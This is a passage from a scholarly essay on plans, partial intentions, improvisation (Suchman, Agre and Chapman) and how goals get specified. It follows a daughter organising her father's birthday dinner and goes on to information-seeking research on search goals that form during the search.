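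Dan might hand over one of his steps, perhaps by getting his son to chop the onions. Grosz and Kraus give an exact condition for *contracting out* an action. A person can contract it out if she can do something else that will get another agent to perform it at the right time and within the right constraints. Kate can contract out her car's oil change if, for example, she can book the car in at a garage and pay the bill. Her plan then includes the steps for hiring the garage instead of the steps for changing the oil, which she doesn't need to know.

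The constraints largely determine how the open steps can be filled in. If dinner has to be ready by seven, every step has to be finished by then, including preparing the onions. The contractor can do anything the constraints allow, so a condition that nobody has put into the plan won't limit him.

Grosz and Hunsberger add a rule about who may fill in the open steps. Members of a group may update their shared intention only in line with a group decision. Otherwise Kate might settle on dinner at Martha's house while Dan settled on Larry's. Once the group has given a step to one person, though, that person alone decides how to do it. The rule is clear for a step like making lasagna. It is less helpful for "organise a dinner", because the daughter may have handed over the whole job without realising that this included deciding what sort of evening it would be.

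None of these programs could work that out for her, because they all look for means to goals that someone has given them. The least-commitment planner never alters the conditions in its Finish step. The 1988 architecture is more flexible, since its opportunity analyser can propose options that serve no current intention. Its deliberation process can then adopt them, but it judges them by the machine's existing desires. Those desires can change, but the design doesn't specify how thinking about a plan might change them. If the daughter's goal is a table, an iced cake and a restaurant, a program could produce a plan that achieves all three even if her father would hate the party.

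## The objection that people improvise rather than follow plans

Kate's appetizer and the least-commitment planner's cake both start from an outline that somebody fills in later. Some critics in anthropology, artificial intelligence and philosophy object that people mostly work out what to do as they go, and that a plan doesn't contain the action even in outline.

### The canoe and the photocopier

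The best-known version of the objection comes from Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Her thesis *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1985), the basis for her 1987 book of the same name, opens by contrasting two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, and if something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the clouds and the sound of water against the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, however much people plan beforehand.

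Her example in the book is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids from above and plans a route down. Once the canoe is in the current, she says, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Planning still helps, because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill. Suchman compares plans to maps. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it, but the map alone doesn't show how the traveller will get past a fallen tree.

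She tested the opposing view on a photocopier. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains that customers could work only three or four of a copier's many functions, which was a commercial problem for Xerox because competitors' copiers had the same three or four. Xerox tried more detailed instructions, but these tended to overwhelm people, so it built a computerised "expert help system" to guide users through each job.

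The help system depended on guessing the user's plan. It could detect a few actions, such as pressing a button, and it matched them to a procedure for a copying job. It then used that procedure to interpret whatever the user did next and to choose which instruction to display.

Suchman videotaped people using the machine for the first time. They puzzled over the instructions, tried things to see what would happen and changed their minds about what a display meant. She could follow all this on the tape, but the machine registered only button presses and similar actions.

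Suppose two users want five copies of an article in a bound journal. They must first make a single loose copy of each page, which they will later feed through the machine automatically. When only one copy comes out, they conclude that something has gone wrong, although the job is going as the designers intended. Suchman calls this kind of trouble a *false alarm*.

Now suppose they discover that they have made single-sided copies by mistake. They return to the opening display and select two-sided copies to correct the job they have just done. The program treats this as a request for a new job and displays its first instruction. They follow it because it looks like a sensible response to what they were trying to do. This kind of misunderstanding, which may go unnoticed for several steps, is called a *garden path*.

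In both cases the users want copies of the article throughout. The program's mistake is about what a particular action means at a particular moment. A person standing beside them would probably have seen the problem or asked about it, but nobody could tell the copier, "We're still on the same job." The study is good evidence against guessing a detailed plan from a few button presses and then interpreting everything else to fit, but it doesn't show that the users had no plan.

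### Directions to the subway

If plans don't determine what people do, they must be useful in some other way. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, suggest that using a plan is like following advice. They contrast this with the approach behind many planning programs, in which a clever planner writes the steps and a simple mechanism carries them out. That mechanism can handle only the events that the planner foresaw. For example, a robot sent to the kitchen for a pen can be programmed to check for a closed door, which would block its way. But if it passes a pen on a desk before it reaches the kitchen, it will miss the pen unless it has an instruction to look for one.

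Their example of advice is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions take up one sentence: left out of the door, to the end of the street, straight over Essex, left up the hill, first right, and the station is on the left. Three people who didn't know the area all got there.

The sentence leaves out a lot. Essex Street had no sign near the crossing. Getting to the hill meant a short detour to the right around a fence, and the walkers had to realise that the entrance to a parking lot wasn't the "first right". They could work this out because they could see the street and knew roughly what the directions were for. Agre and Chapman think using a plan you made yourself works in much the same way.

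They also built Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position, the penguin has to kick a cube into line with a bee, walk round it and kick it again. A conventional planner might write this out as four steps. Pengi instead checks the arrangement on the screen at each moment and makes a suitable move, so it makes the final kick because the cube is now lined up with the bee, not because it has reached step four of a plan.

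Someone watching the game could easily but wrongly conclude that Pengi had the four-step plan. However, Pengi does have a stable goal, which its designers set in advance: to kill bees and avoid being killed. It improvises how to reach that goal. Chapman later made a stronger, more general claim, that plans are neither necessary nor necessarily useful in activity. Pengi supports the claim that plans are unnecessary for one fast game, but Agre and Chapman themselves say that many other activities do require plans.

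### Actions already under way

Some philosophers reach a similar doubt about plans from the way we explain actions. If someone asks the daughter why she is ringing a restaurant, she might reply, "I'm organising my father's birthday dinner." She explains one action by a larger one already in progress. Anscombe gave such explanations a central place, and Michael Thompson built on her work in *Life and Action* (2008). He starts with the action in progress and treats intending to do something as a way of being in the course of doing it, whereas most theories start with the intention, a mental state that then produces the action.

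An action in progress is incomplete. "She is organising a dinner" can be true when she has done almost nothing, and "she was organising a dinner" stays true if the restaurant burns down and the dinner never happens. On this view, it is the organising that is unfinished, so we don't need to imagine an unfinished plan in her head with blanks for the menu and the guests. Her intention is complete only when the dinner is, and she then has nothing left to intend.

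Intentions about the distant future are hard to describe as actions in progress. Someone can intend to retire to the coast in twenty years without having taken any steps towards it, and it's a strain to say that he is already retiring there. Thompson can answer that this is the earliest stage of the action, when very little has happened yet. That may be right, but at that stage the "action in progress" looks a lot like what Bratman calls an intention.

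Thompson agrees with Suchman that no earlier state of mind has to contain the details, but he still holds that the larger action unifies and explains the smaller ones, which Suchman seems ready to give up. The daughter rings the restaurant, collects the cake and writes to her aunt because she is organising a dinner, whether or not she thought of any of these steps beforehand.

### Reading a plan back into what someone did

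The argument that these critics share goes roughly like this:

1. People work out the details of what they do in response to circumstances they meet on the way.
2. Details they work out on the way were not in their earlier intention.
3. So someone who treats the finished action as the carrying out of an earlier plan is inventing at least part of that plan.

Suchman reports an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that shows how readily people invent meaning. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students took the answers as advice. One asked whether he should come to school every evening to study, got a "no", and reported, "He said I shouldn't come to school and study." When an answer contradicted an earlier one, students decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime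 or had some deeper purpose.

The experiment shows that people can find a convincing pattern of intention where there isn't one. It doesn't measure how often they are wrong in ordinary life, where the person answering usually does mean something. A student who thinks he is getting advice from a real counsellor is normally right, even if he misreads the advice.

Bratman can accept all three steps of the argument because he already holds that plans are partial. If we saw him get into a cab at six on Sunday and concluded that he had been planning since Friday to take that cab, we would be wrong, but we would still be right that he had been planning to fly home. To show that we had also invented the plan to fly home, the critics would need the further premise that his earlier commitment played no part in how he settled the details.

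That premise looks false in most of the critics' own examples. Two canoeists with the same skills in the same rapids would paddle differently if one were heading for a campsite downstream and the other wanted to practise turns behind the first big rock. They meet the same current, so the water can't explain the difference. Similarly, the Trukese navigator would steer differently in the same wind if he were going to a different island.

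Suchman could reply that an objective isn't a plan, since her contrast between the navigators treats the two as different. The disagreement is partly about words, because Bratman would count a commitment to reach the island as a partial plan even with the course still open. But he also expects that commitment to affect what the navigator does before arriving, for example by ruling out a fishing trip that would use up the drinking water.

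She has a better reply, which draws on Garfinkel. We often don't know precisely what result we want in advance. We come across something we like and then describe it as what we were after "all along". If that is right, people sometimes read the aim back into their conduct as well as the details. Bratman's reply then doesn't help much when someone hasn't settled the aim.

### Can a plan include the improvising?

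Vera and Simon (1993) defend planning differently, arguing in *Situated Action* that Suchman's idea of a plan is too narrow. They say a good plan for running rapids includes strategies for choosing each action based on current information and for recovering when the canoe drifts off the route, rather than a fixed series of strokes. They add that anyone likely to have to abandon the route would be foolish to attempt the rapids, and that stunt performers often say 99 per cent of the work is in the planning.

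Vera and Simon are right that a plan can tell someone how to respond to surprises. "If the current pushes us right of the rock, make for the bank" is a plan, and a canoeist who has decided on it beforehand will probably do better than one who hasn't. Even the canoeist in Suchman's account gets some of this benefit, because the plan sets her starting conditions, as Vera and Simon acknowledge in a footnote.

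But their definition is very broad. They describe driving in terms of learned rules such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", which an experienced driver applies without noticing. Such a rule may well explain how she stays on the road. But she has that skill whether or not she decides to make a particular journey, so we can't infer from it where she has committed herself to going. If every skill counts as part of a plan, then all skilled action follows a plan, and saying so doesn't answer Suchman's question about what somebody had decided beforehand.

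Much of the 1993 dispute was about whether the brain works by manipulating symbols. In *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) calls it a category error to treat processes in the brain as the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read. Resolving that dispute for either side would not settle whether the canoeist's decision to reach the campsite guides her paddling.

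Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, tries to accommodate improvisation within Bratman's theory. Bratman mostly discusses people who reconsider a plan or decline to. He deliberately sets aside cases in which someone just drops a plan, as he might drop a bridge game in an earthquake. Makowski thinks smaller disruptions of this kind are common in ordinary life, particularly in business, travel and politics. He therefore proposes a further norm, *plasticity*, under which planners should be ready to change their plans as their surroundings change. They should leave some means open on purpose and have substitutes in mind.

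In one of his examples, a traveller has chosen an area of Japan and the dates for his holiday when he learns that a tsunami has flooded the area. The trip was part of a larger plan to see Asia, so he starts planning a visit to Singapore. In another, a businessman called Mark prepares his company for a merger without considering any alternative. He reorganises the administration and pays for advertising, and then the other company withdraws.

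Makowski is surely right that Mark should have had something else in mind. It is less clear that the traveller has changed his plan without reconsidering it, since choosing Singapore seems to take some thought. The example also depends on his larger plan to see Asia, which makes Singapore a sensible substitute. Singapore would be no use to someone who was going to Japan for his sister's wedding, and an assistant that knew only about the cancelled flight couldn't tell which traveller it was helping.

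Makowski allows planners to replace even the goal of a plan. This makes plasticity more realistic, but if both the means and the goal can change, some further commitment must make the result a revised plan rather than a new one. In the Japan example, that commitment is the intention to see Asia. Without such a commitment, plasticity is hard to distinguish from the improvisation Suchman describes.

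Bratman and Suchman can therefore agree that people add detail while they act, and that an observer is wrong to treat all of that detail as part of an earlier intention. They differ over whether a standing commitment guides what people add. It almost certainly does for the canoeists and the photocopier users. The birthday dinner is a harder case. Suppose the daughter visits several restaurants, walks into a small panelled room and says, "This is what I wanted all along." Her commitment to the dinner explains why she was looking at rooms, but not why she prefers this one to the hall.

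## Finding a means, picking between equals and specifying an end

When the daughter sees the panelled room and books it, she fills in part of her plan, but she could be doing any of three things. If she already knew that she wanted a quiet ground-floor room for eight, she has found a means to a definite end. If the restaurant has two such rooms and she takes the one on the left, she has picked between equals. If she didn't know until she saw the room whether the evening should be quiet at all, she has specified an end, which means deciding what a vague aim will consist of.

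### Finding a means

A definite end sets a standard for judging the steps towards it. Bratman wants to catch his flight, so a cab that gets him to the airport an hour late is a mistake, even if he thought it was a good choice when he booked it. A step can also be a mistake because it doesn't help achieve the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives the example of someone who has finished making a salad but obsessively keeps chopping nuts.

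Somebody else can often apply the standard too. If the daughter wants a room that her father can reach without stairs, a stranger can ring the restaurant and find out whether a particular room qualifies. If several rooms do, she needs another basis for choosing, such as price. But she can still be wrong about whether reaching a given room requires stairs, and a visit would show her the mistake.

### Picking between equals

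In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use *choosing* only for decisions based on reasons. People *pick* when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, like a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans. Elsewhere, Ullmann-Margalit describes a bowl of sweets that look identical to you, from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet, but you have no reason to take any particular one.

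In an old puzzle, a donkey starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one to the other. Shoppers choosing between equal cans of soup rarely have this trouble, and it would be silly for them to go without soup because they had no reason to prefer one can.

The options only have to seem equal to the person picking. Two tables may seem equal to the daughter but not to a waiter who knows that one of them wobbles. Once he tells her, she has a reason to take the other table and is no longer picking.

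People sometimes have to pick even when the result matters. Someone who has to open one of two identical doors, knowing only that a fortune is behind one of them, cares a great deal about the result but can still only pick. More thought won't help, because nothing she knows favours either door. People also pick when they could have found reasons with more effort. A traveller could compare forty hotels, but if most of them are fine and he doesn't want to spend his evening comparing them, he can sensibly pick one of the first few.

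Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser think that picking is pervasive, and that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose every can for a reason. They also suggest that picking may lie "at the core of our being". If so, deciding what sort of birthday to hold might be much like taking a can off a shelf, though it takes longer.

### Specifying an end

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward" their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. This seems to limit practical reasoning to finding means. Aurel Kolnai argued the opposite in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

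This view is appealing partly because much of the search for means is ordinary fact-finding. Whether a restaurant has a ramp is a question about the building, and someone with no interest in the dinner could answer it. Choosing between a cab and a bus is hard because the cab costs money Bratman could spend on something else, so he is partly weighing one end against another. The choice may therefore look practical without showing that Kolnai's view is too strong.

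Wiggins (1980) argues in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that Aristotle's phrase covers two relations. Some things are "toward" an end because they cause it, as a cloak causes warmth and a drug relieves pain. Others are "toward" an end because they are part of it, so having them already counts as achieving it, wholly or partly. The taxi that brings the daughter's father to the restaurant is a means to a good evening, while his friends' stories over coffee are part of it.

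Wiggins's point applies to anyone who wants a good holiday. Before they can look for flights, they have to decide what a good holiday would be. It might be ten days of walking with a heavy pack or a week reading novels by a pool. Until they decide, nobody can tell them which flight is best.

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives another example. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, invested about half a billion francs in a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changes or intermediate stops. A commuter might well say that we should build it, but Millgram asks "build what?" The goal wasn't definite enough for suppliers to bid on a part, so somebody first had to finish deciding what they wanted built.

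Henry Richardson gave the idea its most systematic treatment in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. Its chapter *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms. Roughly, a narrower end specifies a broader one if achieving the narrower end would always achieve the broader one too, and if it adds something relevant about who, where, when or how. Suppose the daughter wants "a warm evening" for her father. "A relaxed, affectionate supper at my house with the six people he sees every week" specifies that aim. "An evening that costs less than £500" doesn't, because an evening could meet that budget without being warm.

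She couldn't have deduced the supper from her aim, because she has nothing like a rule that she must hold every evening that would be warm. As Richardson puts it, the ends people begin with need not be "absolute", or strictly universal. She can therefore narrow her aim to the supper without contradicting it.

Looking for means can lead her to reconsider the end. If her kitchen is too small, she can borrow a bigger one or rethink whether to hold the supper at home. She may also have to start before she can think it through properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* suggests that perhaps nobody can adequately reason about how to repair a stone wall, or make an omelette from the ingredients to hand, without starting.

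It is also hard to know when she has done it well. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, discuss people who want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends but are unclear about what either requires. They point out that reflection on such aims has no straightforward criteria for success, and that it is often unclear when someone has finished. These difficulties encourage the view, which they trace to David Hume, that people can reason about means but not about their final ends.

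A follower of Hume might say that the daughter has nothing to specify, because she wants to please her father, and the supper and a big party are two possible means. That is right if she wants whichever evening he would enjoy more, which is a factual question his oldest friend may know the answer to. But "pleasing him" can be as vague as "a warm evening". He might laugh more at the party and remember the supper for longer, and she would still have to decide which of those she wanted.

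### Finding out or deciding

Suppose a small supper at home and a large party with speeches would both be warm evenings, and the daughter chooses the supper. Some would say she has discovered what she wanted all along. Others would say the question was open until she answered it.

Specifying an end often feels like recognising something. The daughter may turn down four ideas in a row with "No, not that" before she can say what she is looking for, which suggests that she was comparing them with something. She can also get it wrong. If she books the hall because her brother did the same for his father-in-law, she may admit later that she never really wanted it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter connect specification with self-understanding and call it "interpretative reflection". A 2014 edition of the entry called it "clarificatory".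 Both words suggest that there is already something to interpret or clarify.

She clearly starts with something, including her affection for her father and her memories of his other birthdays, but it is less clear that this adds up to a preference for the supper. "No, not that" shows that her aim rules out some evenings, but it could still allow both the supper and the party.

The feeling of recognition is weak evidence as well, because she might have had the same feeling about the party. If she had run into one of her father's old colleagues on her way to look at rooms and heard a new story about her father, she might have gone home to plan the party, convinced that she had wanted it all along. If both endings are believable, her earlier state of mind probably didn't contain the answer.

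Someone who thinks she is uncovering what she already wanted could reply that what she really wanted is whatever she would choose after reflecting calmly with all the facts. This works only if she would choose the same plan for the evening regardless of which facts she considered first. Even then, she has not made that choice yet, which matters if an assistant claims to have inferred her intention.

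Wiggins offers a better way to keep the idea of discovery. On his reading of Aristotle, discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, and we wish for the good because we think it good, not the other way round. The daughter could then discover something about what makes a good seventieth birthday for a man like her father, and she could be right or wrong about it even if she had no earlier preference of her own to uncover.

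Those who say that she settles an open question have a different difficulty, because they must explain why her answer isn't arbitrary. Richardson took this up in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), where he argues that it is rational to specify an end according to how well it fits the person's other ends. Suppose the daughter's father is tired by nine o'clock, she wants him to have time with her children, and she has promised her husband that they will spend less this year. The supper fits all of this better than the party does. But suppose also that the firm where her father worked for forty years closed in the spring without even a farewell lunch, and that she wants somebody to thank him in public. The party fits that wish, and the supper hardly does.

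Fit can rule out many options and still leave more than one. According to the encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning, the norms of practical thinking in general likewise permit only certain pathways but don't prescribe a single one. The daughter's brother can point out her mistake if she forgets how early her father gets tired. But if she has taken everything into account and both evenings still fit, nobody can show her that choosing the supper was wrong.

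In that situation, it seems more accurate to say that she decides. "Uncovering" is the right word when she had already made up her mind and only needed help putting it into words.

### Neither better nor equal

Even if both evenings fit, choosing between them seems different from choosing between the two tables, where she could toss a coin. If the restaurant offers a free bottle of wine with the left-hand table, she takes that table, because the two were equal before and the wine makes one slightly better. But it would be odd if a free bottle from the hall, offered with the party, decided what kind of birthday her father had.

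Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, builds an argument on this difference, which she calls the small-improvement argument. One of her examples is a choice between a career in accounting and a career in skydiving. With a small rise in salary as the improvement, the argument goes like this:

1. For a certain person, neither career is better than the other.
2. A small rise in salary makes the accounting career slightly better than it was.
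3. If the two careers had been equally good, the better-paid accounting career would now be better than skydiving.
4. It isn't better than skydiving.
5. So the two careers were not equally good.

The third step holds because if two things have exactly the same value, any improvement to one, however small, puts it ahead. The supper would give the daughter's father ease and time with people he loves, and the party would give him thanks for his working life. A bottle of wine makes the party slightly better as a party, but it doesn't help her compare thanks with ease. A large enough change could still decide the matter, for instance if he came out of hospital the day before and could sit up for only an hour.

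Chang concludes that such options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She regards parity as a fourth relation alongside "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". As she explains in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she argues for it by elimination, so her argument depends heavily on whether she can exclude the other explanations.

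One possibility is that one evening really is better and the daughter doesn't know which. The wine wouldn't help her then either, just as slipping a postcard into one of two closed suitcases wouldn't help anyone guess which is heavier. In that case, she should find out more about what her father would like.

Another is that the two evenings can't be compared at all. Chang's reply is the *chaining argument*. It starts with a dreadful party, in an unheated hall full of strangers, which is plainly worse than the supper. Small improvements, first heating, then one old friend, then another, turn it into the party the daughter has in mind. The dreadful party was comparable with the supper, and it is hard to believe that one extra friend could make the comparison impossible. So the finished party should be comparable with the supper too.

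Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". In the puzzle of the heap, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. The argument may go wrong in the same way. *Parity and Comparability* also questions the principle that small differences can't destroy comparability, since anyone who believes in incomparable options has reason to reject it.

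Vagueness may also undermine the small-improvement argument. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, claims that the argument can't be used to distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in expressions like "better than". Chang accepts that the argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness and tries to rule it out separately.

Chang rejects the view that each evening's value is a range instead of a single number, and offers a proof that ranges of this kind can't represent parity. On that view, the supper might be worth 60 to 80 and the party 65 to 85. Adding one point to either would leave the ranges overlapping, so neither would come out ahead. The daughter doesn't need to wait for this debate to be settled, because on any of these accounts except ignorance, she can know all the relevant facts and still have a real decision to make.

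In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) says that difficult choices typically involve important consequences and a clash of values. She argues that rational choice theory does not allow for choices that are difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult. The daughter could do every calculation correctly and still not know whether ease or thanks should matter more on the 14th.

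Wallace and Kiesewetter note that Chang has also defended a hybrid view, in which some reasons come from a person's will rather than from the value of the options. By committing herself to an evening of ease, the daughter might give herself a reason for the supper that she didn't have before. Many philosophers doubt that people can create reasons just by adopting an end, since anyone could then justify a pointless project by taking it up. That worry is weaker here, because both evenings were worth holding anyway. Once she has committed herself to the supper, the free wine at the hall no longer matters, and she can check whether eight people will fit round her table.

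## Search goals that form during the search

People often start looking things up before they have decided what they want. The daughter might go to a library to find something for her toast on the 14th, knowing only that it should mention the firm where her father worked for forty years. Designers of library and database search systems long assumed instead that a searcher arrives with a definite need, expresses it as a query, and gets back the one set of documents that best matches it.

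Bates (1989) writes in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* that information scientists had worked for over 25 years with a model that treats the user's need as fixed during a search. This made experiments manageable because researchers could measure how well a system met a single need. In the 1960s, Gerard Salton improved on the model with a system that revised the query after users said which of the first results they preferred. But he still treated the need behind the query as fixed. Bates points out that a user who read some results and then wanted something else would have spoiled the experiment.

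### From a vague need to a query

Reference librarians already knew that people rarely ask for what they want straight away. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed librarians about how they deal with this and described four levels of a question. In the daughter's case, they might look like this:

1. The *visceral need* is the actual need, which she has not expressed and may not be able to. She feels that the toast she has drafted could be about anybody's father.
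2. The *conscious need* is her own rambling description of it, something like "the firm, or what he did there all day".
3. The *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question, such as "What did his department make?"
4. The *compromised need* is the question she puts to the library, adapted to what she thinks it can supply: "Do you have a history of the firm?"

A librarian who hears only the last question may hand her a book about mergers. Taylor thought a good librarian works back from that question to the formalized need and, if possible, to the conscious one. The need can be very different from the request. For example, one person who asked whether a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. Taylor found that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it.

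The person with the rats may have already known what the problem was, in which case the librarian only had to find out. But Taylor also believed that people's needs change as they learn more, and one of his librarians described the job as helping the inquirer "decide what it is he wants". Helping someone decide is a different service from finding out what they already want, even if both begin with the same conversation.

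Nicholas Belkin's theory, published in 1980, explains why some people can't state their need at all. He called the need an *anomalous state of knowledge*. Someone recognises that she doesn't know enough to deal with a problem, but she generally can't specify what information she lacks. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, used this idea to criticise systems that look for the document most like the query. It's odd to expect a searcher's description of what she doesn't know to resemble an author's account of what he knows. The daughter, for example, can't describe the perfect story about her father's job before she finds it.

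Belkin and his colleagues interviewed 35 people about their problems and turned the interviews into networks of associated words. They judged that matching a query to the most similar document would suit only two of the 35. They based this judgment on what seemed intuitively appropriate for each network, not on a count of failed searches.

Lacking knowledge is different from having an undecided goal. A man whose boiler bangs at night can't say what information he needs, but he knows he wants the banging to stop. The daughter doesn't know what there is to find out about the firm, and she also hasn't decided what sort of toast to give. Belkin and colleagues expected a user's view of the problem to change with each exchange with the system, but this was part of their theory and they had not measured it.

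### Picking berries

In Bates's *berrypicking* model, people gather information the way they pick blueberries, a few at a time from bushes scattered through the forest. She combined this with the idea of an *evolving search*, in which each find can change the searcher's idea of what she is looking for. The two usually go together in her account, though she notes that someone could gather information bit by bit without the need changing.

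The daughter might start by looking up the firm's name in the library catalogue and finding a local history, which gives the year the firm was founded. She writes it down. A footnote leads her to a magazine article about a flood at the works in 1987, when the drawing office staff carried forty years of plans upstairs. Her father worked in that office. She copies out the story, and by now she would rather talk about the people he worked with than about the firm.

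She therefore stops searching for the firm's history and asks for its staff magazine. She goes through every issue from 1985 to 1990, which Bates calls a "journal run", and finds a photograph of her father with three apprentices. Then she looks for other work by the man who wrote the flood article and finds a collection of interviews. In one of them, a former apprentice says that her father stayed late every Thursday to teach him to read technical drawings. She next searches for the apprentice's phone number.

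She goes home with a date, a story, a photograph and a name, each from a different source. She couldn't have asked for most of them at the start because she didn't know they existed. She probably won't use the founding year, the first thing she looked for, in the toast.

However, she was preparing a toast for her father the whole time. The general goal also stays the same in Bates's model, in which one person takes many actions to complete the research satisfactorily. This is close to Bratman's picture of a firm commitment with open details.

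Some of Bates's evidence concerns only how people search. In a survey she cites, over 87 per cent of social science faculty said that abstracting journals were at most an occasional source of references for the articles they used. They relied much more on following footnotes. This counts against designing every system around a single subject search, but it doesn't show that goals change during a search, since scholars can follow footnotes without changing what they are looking for.

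### A new goal or a better query

A defender of the older model could say that the daughter's need never changed, because she always wanted something warm and true to say about her father's working life. Asking for "a history of the firm" was a poor way to get it, and asking for the staff magazine was a better one.

This objection is serious because a query's wording reveals so little about the need behind it. In *Beyond the Commons*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz found that people differed greatly in which results they considered relevant to the same web query. Someone can presumably also reword a query without changing what she needs, so a list of her queries can't settle whether her goal changed.

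She may also have moved on to the next part of the task. The textbook Search User Interfaces describes searchers who form new subquestions as they answer earlier ones. Once Bratman decides to take a cab to the airport, he stops looking up buses and starts looking up cab firms. There was nothing wrong with his first query, and he still wants to catch the same flight.

The best-known observational studies differ in how much evidence they provide about goals that form during a search. For *The Perfect Search Engine Is Not Enough* (2004), Teevan, Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 15 computer science graduate students at MIT twice a day for five days, asking what they had last looked for in their e-mail, in their files and on the web. The students often moved towards a target in small steps, which the researchers called *orienteering*. To find a professor's office number, one student, Jim, went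 to her department's home page, then its staff directory, then a list of visiting faculty, instead of typing her name and "office number" into a search engine.

The students used keywords in 34 of 81 searches for a specific piece of information, compared with 23 of 42 searches for general information. The researchers had expected the opposite, since someone who knows exactly what she wants should find it easier to ask for it directly. The sample is too small and unusual for these proportions to generalise well, but the interviews show that people can search indirectly for something even when their goal never changes. Another student, Rachel, knew which document she wanted but couldn't describe its contents or say where it was. She found it by recognising one folder after another. So someone who can't describe what she wants may already have decided on it.

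Vicki O'Day and Robin Jeffries (1993) came closer to observing changes in goals. They studied clients of professional searchers, people with complicated and recurring needs such as keeping up with business competitors. The results of one search tended to give the clients new goals, which led to searches in new directions. *Modern Information Retrieval* summarises the pattern as a series of connected but diverse searches on one "problem-based theme". Since the theme stayed the same, at least some of the new goals may have been further steps in solving the same problem. For example, a client might learn that a rival has bought a factory and then ask what the factory makes. The question is new, but he may still be trying to find out what the rival is planning.

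Carol Kuhlthau's research on students offers the best evidence of goals forming during a search. Kuhlthau (1991) was part of a wider shift in the field from methods of representing documents to the problem the user is trying to solve. In a series of studies, she surveyed people about their thoughts and feelings at the start, middle and end of a search task, and used the results to develop a six-stage model: starting the task, selecting a topic, exploring it, forming a focus, collecting material and presenting the result. Students typically felt optimistic once they had a topic, confused as they read about it, and more confident after they formed a focus.

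The confusion is hard to explain if what students find only helps them express a need they already had. Rutgers University's *Information Search Process*, a summary of the model, states as a principle that information commonly increases uncertainty early in a search. That could happen even if the need were fixed, simply because the topic turned out to be bigger than the student expected. Forming a focus is better evidence that goals form during the search, because a student who has chosen the French Revolution but not what to argue about it hasn't settled what her paper will be. But a school assignment nearly guarantees this, since the teacher asks students to find their own focus, so it would be risky to infer that goals are equally unsettled when people look up train times.

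### How to tell the difference

To distinguish new goals from better queries, a researcher would need a record of what people wanted before they began searching. Asking them afterwards isn't enough, because they may think they had a new goal from the start. Asking them to write down what they need beforehand is better, but Rachel would have written very little.

One solution would be to have people rate examples before and after they search. The daughter could rate how well a company history, an anecdote about a flood and a photograph of some apprentices would each suit her toast. If her queries changed but her ratings didn't, she was probably finding better ways to ask for the same thing. If her ratings changed, the researcher would still have to ask why, since the daughter might have learned that her father hated the firm's owners and so never enjoyed hearing about its history. A second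 group should rate the examples twice without searching in between, because people also change their minds when left to think, and rating the examples might give them ideas. Researchers face much the same difficulty when they study shoppers' preferences and changing software requirements.

Taylor used part of this design. He had about twenty undergraduates at Lehigh University choose a question that interested them, consider what they would accept as an answer, and record any later change to the question. He also told them beforehand that the question might change, which may have encouraged them to change it. One student wanted to know how the amplifier in a particular computer memory unit worked. When he ran out of specific data, he asked instead how such amplifiers are analysed in general. He would presumably still have welcomed an answer to his first question.

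Kuhlthau's surveys also followed people from before a search until after it, and covered more of the process than a single interview could. But neither she nor Taylor asked people to judge the same possible answers before and after the search. Their records support the view that some searchers work out their goals as they go. They don't show how often this happens, or how much of the change is in the wording rather than in the goal.

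### Searching by conversation

Someone who searches by talking to a language model doesn't have to reduce her question to a catalogue heading. The daughter can type her whole rambling question, including her worry that the toast is dull. This removes one reason people had for compromising their questions, though it doesn't help with anything she hasn't thought about yet.

Drawing on earlier research, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) write in *Conversations in Space* that users' goals often emerge during such conversations. They focus on a practical problem this creates, since people may want to explore several directions but a chat runs in a single line. They began with eight experienced users, five of them software developers. Many couldn't say what they wanted until the session prompted them to reflect. This resembles what Belkin's theory describes, but the sessions also asked people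 to sketch their ideal tool, so some may have been struggling to describe a better chat program.

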